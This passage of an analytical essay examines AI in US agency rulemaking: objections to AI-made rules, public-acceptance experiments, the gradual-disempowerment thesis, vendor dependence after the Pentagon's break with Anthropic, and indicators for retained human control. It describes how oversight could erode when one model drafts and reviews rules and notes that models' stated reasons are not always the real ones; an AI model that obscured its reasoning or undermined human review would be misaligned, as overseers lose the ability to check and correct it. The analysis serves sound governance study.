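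Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Volkov adds that algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. That may work as a reply for an algorithm that governs alone, but in rulemaking the agency still has duties to consider comments and give reasons, whatever software it uses.

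### Someone to answer for the rule

If a machine owes no duties, nobody can hold it to any. This leads to the objection that whoever makes binding rules must be answerable for them, and a machine can't be because it can't face consequences.

Coglianese and Lai reply that holding the system's operators accountable is enough. Facing consequences matters largely because it leads to better decisions, and correcting a model may be easier than reforming an official. Most civil servants who draft rules never appear before a congressional committee either, because the Secretary answers for their work.

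This reply works as long as the person who answers for the rule also made the choice. If the Secretary can tell a committee only that the model recommended 250 feet, the committee learns whom to blame but not whether anyone weighed safety against cost. The Secretary may even blame the model to escape responsibility, which some philosophers call agency laundering. The government tried this in the humanities case, when it attributed any discrimination in DOGE's labels to ChatGPT.

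### The expertise that justified delegation

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, question whether agencies that automate should keep their power. An agency that relies on systems its staff don't understand gives up the expertise and flexibility that justified delegating power to it.

Their main example is the Arkansas Department of Human Services, which in 2016 replaced nurses' judgments about disabled people's home care with an algorithm from a software company. The algorithm reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". In court, officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked, had missed errors that the residents' lawyers found, and often lacked the expertise to find them. In Michigan, a system for detecting benefit fraud was wrong 85 percent of the time.

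Calo and Citron acknowledge that lawsuits probably reveal the worst systems and that their cases mostly involve state agencies. Those cases also concern decisions about individuals, not regulations. The software in them was far less flexible than a current language model, which can answer questions about brakes, adjust to new evidence and give reasons, though not always the real ones. Calo and Citron worry less about contractors, who at least know their subject and can explain their decisions, but the contrast between contractors and software is weaker now than it was in 2021.

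But a model's expertise does not automatically become the agency's. If nobody at the Transportation Department can tell good advice about brakes from bad, Congress might as well consult the model directly. Calo and Citron write, "A Congress of machines has no need for a middle person." The Department's officials can still contribute by weighing safety against cost and answering for the result, but only if they know enough to disagree with the model. Bell warns that agency leaders may find data specialists even harder to manage than the staff the software replaced.

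Ordinary agencies lose expertise too, through budget cuts and outsourcing, and Calo and Citron think agencies most likely turned to automation because they were short of money. They want agencies to adopt tools that add to the agencies' expertise. A model that finds brake tests the Department's engineers had overlooked would qualify.

### How far each objection reaches

The four objections apply differently to an AI system that issues a rule, recommends one or drafts it.

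| Objection | Decider | Recommender | Drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens can't examine the reasons | Applies unless the system's published case is complete | Applies if the advice hides a value choice | Mostly avoided if the Secretary supplies the reasons |
| People can't take part | Applies | Applies if commenters can't tell what would change the advice | Mostly avoided if people chose the policy and read the comments |
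| Nobody can answer for the choice | Applies | Avoided if the Secretary makes the choice and can defend it | Avoided on the same condition |
| The agency gives up its expertise | Applies | Applies if staff can't judge the advice | Applies over time if staff stop working through the arguments themselves |

Only the objection about answerability is limited to AI systems that decide on rules themselves. It doesn't apply to systems that recommend rules, as long as the Secretary really judges their advice. The objection about expertise applies most broadly, because an agency can lose knowledge even while its officials make every decision.

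A strong record gives a Secretary good reason to take an AI recommender's advice seriously, just as it would with a human adviser, but it doesn't entitle either of them to issue the rule.

### What people accept

Researchers distinguish whether a rule is legitimate from whether people regard it as legitimate, which they call perceived legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation*, criticize theorists who confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with qualities such as accuracy and fairness. People may accept a rule because someone misled them about it, or resent one that officials had the right to make. Acceptance still matters in practice, because governments depend on voluntary compliance. Abiri warns that even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a crisis of legitimacy.

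*With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment by two of the three researchers about the European Union's budget. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer panel each read one of three accounts of who sets the budget: EU politicians, an AI system alone, or politicians who approve an AI system's proposal. They then rated that arrangement on five-point scales.

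| Rating, compared with politicians alone | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians approve |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Fairness and appropriateness of the process | 0.35 lower | No significant difference |
| Likelihood of achieving the EU's goals | 0.22 lower | No significant difference |
| Approval of the budget | 0.35 lower | No significant difference |

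Every respondent saw the same chart of how the EU would spend the money. They thought less of the budget when a machine had chosen it, so results alone didn't determine their approval. But they had no track record to judge by, and the experiment can't show whether years of good budgets would have changed their minds. Politicians also scored low on citizens' chance to take part, averaging 1.9 out of 5.

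In the newer experiment, 1,205 Germans read about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed the sites using technical and geographical data and information about local acceptance. In the other, a citizens' council proposed them. A regional authority made the final decision in both. Respondents thought the council gave citizens slightly more say, but the researchers detected no difference in how respondents rated the process or its results. Presenting energy supply as a matter of national security had no significant effect on these comparisons.

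A citizens' council is more participatory than the offices that usually prepare regulations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The respondents also answered in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and opinion may have moved in either direction since.

Together, the two experiments suggest that people object less to an AI that recommends than to one that decides. Lünich and colleagues also cite a German survey in which only about 15 percent favored using AI in political decisions. Perhaps people dislike the general idea more than a concrete arrangement in which a public authority makes the final decision.

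### Whether voters could authorize AI rulemaking

Voters might come to trust AI to do more than make recommendations. Stone and Mittelstadt examine whether automated systems could gain legitimacy from consent, reasons the public can accept, or democratic authorization. They find that the first two can work for some systems but face serious difficulties, and they consider democratic authorization more promising.

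A rule on stopping distances for trucks, for example, binds truckers whether or not they consent to it, and reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how much to spend to prevent a death. A vote can settle what the government will do while they still disagree.

Suppose voters elect a Congress that has promised to let an AI system set stopping distances for trucks, and Congress passes the statute. This would answer the complaint that nobody gave the system its power. But the Constitution would still require an officer to issue binding rules, and changing that might take an amendment. The vote also wouldn't show that the system makes good decisions. And although a majority may choose a policy for everyone, truckers who voted the other way would still be entitled to hear from the government why the rule binds them.

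The rules' legitimacy would also depend heavily on what voters had approved. A vote for "AI rulemaking" in general would leave as much undecided as a statute that says "reasonable cost". Voters would decide far more if the proposal named the system, limited it to stopping distances and set the value of preventing a death at $13 million. Even then, approval of one model wouldn't obviously cover the next version, which might give the same evidence different weight.

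The authorization would also have to remain revocable, because future voters have as much right to govern themselves as current ones, and a permanent transfer of power would take that right away. Many democracies let unelected central bankers set interest rates, partly because supporters think they get better results than politicians would. But those bankers serve limited terms and explain their choices in public, and legislatures can change their powers.

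A right to repeal the statute might not be enough in the United States, because the President could veto the repeal and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override it. If the statute had an expiry date, the system would lose its power after, say, four years unless elected members voted to renew it. The Department would then need people who could still set a stopping distance without the system.

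## How officials could lose control gradually

An agency can lose the people who know how to set a stopping distance without anyone deciding to give the job to AI. Researchers call the wider process gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over institutions step by step as AI takes over the work that gave them influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if no AI system tries to seize power.

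### Why governments answer to people

Citizens influence a government openly when they vote, protest or comment on a proposed rule. Kulveit and colleagues think citizens may have more influence, though less visibly, through the government's need for their work and cooperation. Taxpayers fund the state, soldiers defend it and officials run it. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. Officials can also question or refuse an order. If AI did most of the work governments now need people to do, elections could continue, but governments would have less reason to care what voters wanted.

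Kulveit and colleagues also draw on political science research about rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil. These states tend to depend less on their citizens because they tax them less. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, so a country's existing institutions matter too.

The part about AI is mostly supposition and is worded that way. Politicians "might ostensibly make the decisions" while asking AI systems what to pass, how to write it and "what the law even is". Review of the systems' work "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial, but they don't estimate its probability or test the idea on any government agency. The version they presented at a machine-learning conference, *Position* (2025), is a position paper, which argues for a view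 instead of reporting new results.

They worry about the whole economy, culture and state, and ultimately about human extinction. The same worry applied to rulemaking is more modest and easier to check. A Secretary of Transportation depends on engineers, lawyers and economists, who can object to a bad rule, slow it down or tell a reporter about it. If AI replaces them, the Secretary may keep signing rules while losing the ability to tell whether those rules should be different.

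### From drafting to dependence

Agency officials could lose control gradually through a chain of five developments. Staff stop drafting and lose the skill, the agency produces more than reviewers can read, overseers adopt AI to keep up, one vendor's model does several of these jobs, and going back becomes expensive. The evidence is much stronger for some of these links than for others.

There is good evidence that some officials want staff to draft less. Under the Transportation Department's plan, Gemini would write the text and staff would proofread it. The department has lost thousands of employees. ProPublica reported that Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official there, predicted at a January 2026 conference that people would eventually fall back to overseeing "AI-to-AI interactions".

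Staff might then lose the skill, but this is conjecture. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) sets out the theory that institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and bypass it, becoming less able to exercise it each time. Under this theory, people eventually lose power while keeping their votes and formal authority. Arkansas officials who couldn't find the errors in their home-care algorithm fit this pattern, but they had bought the system from a company and may never have had the skill to check it. Nobody seems to have measured whether people who write rules with AI get worse at writing them without it.

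An agency could also lose the skill by not hiring new rule writers. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in abilities that they think AI will soon replace. A department that stopped recruiting junior rule writers in 2026 might notice no difference until its senior lawyers retired.

The gap between output and review grows partly because AI drafting can increase the number of rules without increasing the time available to review them. Suppose an agency has 10,000 hours a year for reviewing rules, or about five people's working time. If it issues 20 rules a year, each gets 500 hours. If AI drafting raises the number to 200, each gets 50 hours, though the Secretary still signs every one. The agency could still spend 500 hours on each of its 10 most important rules, but that would leave about 26 hours for each of the other 190.

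The change can be gradual. If the number of rules grows by 26 percent a year, it rises from 20 to 200 in ten years, and the time officials have for each rule falls by about a fifth every year. Because the change is spread over a decade, no one has an obvious reason to object in any single year.

AI could do some of the reviewing. Suppose it checks citations and calculations so well that people need only 200 hours to review a rule as thoroughly as they once did in 500. The agency could then properly review 50 rules a year, which is a real gain, but it still couldn't properly review 200. The example assumes that agencies will use AI to issue many more rules. The Transportation Department's general counsel wanted to do this, telling colleagues, "We're flooding the zone." But no published count shows that AI has increased the number of federal rules.

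Overseers who have a great many drafts to review have an obvious reason to use AI themselves. Some outsiders already use it to search public comments, but there is little public evidence on how much judges, congressional committees or White House reviewers rely on it to check rules. If they come to rely on it, their oversight will depend heavily on what the software shows them.

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) illustrates this gradual loss of control with the history of imperial China. After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors wanted military orders to travel faster than the civil service could carry them, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The messengers gradually gained the authority to put some reports first and delay others, and their power eventually exceeded the chancellor's, although the emperor still had the final say. Niu argues that AI systems which select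 documents and write drafts could gain similar influence, because approving a polished draft is easier than reviewing the record behind it.

Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitized governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that such governments may absorb failures internally before the public sees them. The same pattern would appear if these governments actually had fewer failures, so the comparison only weakly supports the theory.

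The danger grows if the same model writes the rule, summarizes the comments and reviews the result. Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and a model's check misses 20. A second, independent check that also misses one error in five would leave 4, but a second check by the same model might miss all 20 again. DOGE planned something close to this arrangement, with SweetREX handling a repeal from first assessment to final rule. No public record shows that any agency has taken a rule through all these stages with one model.

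### What it costs to leave

The best evidence concerns how hard it is to change vendors. In February 2026 the Defense Department declared Anthropic, an AI company, a supply chain risk after it refused to lift some of its limits on military use. The department had used Anthropic's model Claude to analyze intelligence through a system called Maven, and had to move this work to other models, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). It planned to finish by the end of August. But Claude was part of several systems, and the department did not stop using it until about October, eight months after the declaration, according to the Korean news report *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes this as a fast-tracked move.

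A drafting tool for truck rules should be easier to replace than part of a military intelligence system. The case also shows that a government can stop using a vendor if it is determined to. But the department replaced Claude with other companies' AI, so the case doesn't show how hard it would be to go back to working without AI.

An agency may also lose access to a model without choosing to. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would disable its two top models for all customers after the government imposed export controls on them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Ten days later, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that parts of the National Security Agency could no longer use one of them. An agency relying on either model in the middle of a rulemaking would have needed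 another model or people who could finish the rule themselves.

The price of AI can also change. Federal agencies could buy access to Claude for $1 per user under a deal that Anthropic extended by a month in September (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*). As that extension neared its end, the government announced a 40 percent discount on usage-based prices (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). An agency that let its drafting staff go while AI was almost free could later be charged for every draft. But usage charges might also discourage it from producing far more rules than it needs.

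None of this amounts to permanent loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both influence and any realistic means of restoring it, which excludes mere dependence and temporary delegation. An agency that could rehire its lawyers within two years has a serious problem but has not permanently lost control.

### Why courts may not notice

Each step in making a rule may be lawful. Congress grants the power to an officer, and the officer signs the rule. In the preamble, the agency answers the significant comments and connects the evidence to its choice. A judge who reviews the 140th rule of the year will normally see only the record for that rule. The record may not show that officials had 50 hours to spend on the rule, and no statute sets a minimum time.

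A challenger who knew about the other 199 rules would still struggle to bring them into the case. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), the Supreme Court held that people suing under the Administrative Procedure Act must challenge a particular agency action and cannot ask a court to improve a whole program. The number of rules, the departure of staff and the choice of vendor mostly result from management decisions, each of which may be reasonable by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues more generally that reasonable decisions can combine to weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise what AI systems do.

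The problem is worse because silent approval was enough in *Consumers' Research*. That approach suits a case about one quarterly charge, but it doesn't make clear when approval has become too routine to count. Caputo's proposed audits would reveal more about the AI systems, but a system can pass every audit while the agency loses the people who could question the system's advice.

Congress is better placed to notice the trend because it can ask about all 200 rules at once and pay for more reviewers. But it would need figures that agencies do not currently publish.

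### Reasons to doubt the chain

The people who oversee agencies were losing control of technical rules long before language models existed. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on the complicated air pollution case that became *Chevron*: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." If AI could explain such a case to a judge or a congressional aide, people outside the agency would regain some control.

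This is the most hopeful reply, and most of the tools it requires exist. It works best when overseers choose their own model and write their own questions. But companies can use the same tools. Broughel cites the law professor Wendy Wagner's work on "information capture", in which well-funded groups fill a docket with technical material until others can't afford to take part. AI reduces the work of both producing and reading such material, and it is hard to say which effect will be larger.

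Agencies have also adapted to powerful technologies before. Caputo begins with the railroads, which overwhelmed courts and legislatures in the nineteenth century. Congress responded in 1887 by creating a commission of experts who used statistics and the telegraph. It passed the Administrative Procedure Act after government grew in the 1930s, and judges later adapted their methods to computer models and complex science. Each time, the law required agencies to keep records and give reasons, and they remained accountable, though the number of procedures grew.

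Kulveit and colleagues would answer that earlier machines left the judgment to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone has to know which sum to do. AI systems can increasingly do both. Caputo agrees that people had to process the complexity that earlier technologies created, and he sees an opportunity in AI taking over some of that work. History therefore gives some reason for confidence in legal institutions, but less reason to think the expert staff they relied on will remain.

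In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes all the gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out feedback that slows it, and for describing societies that slide toward disaster without serious opposition. People respond to what they believe a technology will do, so fear of losing control may produce protests, laws and political conflict that change the outcome.

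Rulemaking already offers examples of such resistance. Transportation Department employees described the Gemini plan to reporters, advocacy groups sued for records of SweetREX, and a judge reversed the humanities terminations. Jedlička is right that any realistic forecast has to include this resistance. But much of it came from people inside the agencies or from documents they had written. An agency with fewer staff has fewer people who might object, so resistance may weaken when the public needs it.

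In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, Tom Davidson sees little reason why presidents and company heads would lose control of AI systems that do what their users want. Ordinary people might lose influence, but a small group would gain it. Davidson guesses, without using a model, that a future in which all people lose power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

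For rulemaking, the evidence for this danger is stronger. In the humanities case, two DOGE employees using ChatGPT overrode the agency's acting chairman. A President who can dismiss agency heads and replace their staff with an AI system that follows orders could change hundreds of rules with a few prompts, taking control of rulemaking away from Congress and the public.

One danger can still lead to the other. An official may use AI to get around expert staff, then find that nobody left can explain what the system is doing. Formal power also doesn't guarantee real power. British governments act in the King's name, for example, but he no longer decides their policy. However, British monarchs lost their power largely through open conflict, in civil war and revolution.

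Davidson adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. A better stopping distance would save lives, but an AI system can be aligned with the President, the department or the statute, and the distance it chooses may depend on which. Davidson also says that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, but this is true only if someone can see the problem developing.

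### Measuring retained control

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation and AI's role in forming policy. An agency needs narrower indicators that it can collect every year. Four would cover most of the chain, though officials could misread or manipulate any of them.

**The share of AI drafts that officials reject or substantially change** is a test of whether their approval means anything. If it falls from 40 percent to 5 percent, the reviewers may have stopped reading, or the drafts may have improved. The agency can help distinguish the two by deliberately removing evidence from some drafts. If reviewers still notice the missing evidence for 280 feet as often as before, better drafts are the more likely explanation. A high share can also mislead, because staff who know their changes are being counted may reword sentences without changing the policy. The agency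 should therefore count policy changes separately.

An agency needs a practical test of whether its staff can still write rules without AI. Once a year, a team could take a real problem, such as an exemption for tow trucks, and produce a proposed rule and its reasons without AI. The agency might pass only because it chose an easy rule or its best people. Suppose 9 of 12 lawyers can do the work, but all 9 learned it before the agency adopted AI. The agency could lose the ability when they retire, so it should report results for newer staff separately. A team that works more slowly without AI should still pass, because the test is meant to show whether people can do the work at all.

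**The time needed to change vendors** shows how well the agency could respond if a vendor raised its price or withdrew a model. The Defense Department needed about eight months. The time alone can mislead, since an agency might switch in a week because it never tests the replacement, or take much longer because it tests carefully. The figure should therefore cover the whole process, including a comparison of the old and new models' advice on past rules. An agency that can change vendors quickly and carefully may still be unable to work without AI.

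**Review hours per rule** would show the fall from 500 hours to 50. But an agency could combine its 200 rules into 40 packages and report 250 hours for each, without anyone reading more. An average can also hide neglected rules if a few others received close attention, and a reviewer may achieve more in an hour with a good checking tool than without one. Publishing the hours for each major rule, along with its length and the number of policy choices it contains, would make the measure harder to manipulate.

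Congress could go further and limit how many AI-drafted rules an agency issues to the number its staff can review. If staff had 10,000 hours for review and each rule required at least 200, the limit would be 50. The agency would then have a reason to hire reviewers before it produced more drafts. It would also have a reason to log hours that nobody worked, so an outside auditor such as GAO would need to question some of the reviewers about the rules they were listed as reviewing.
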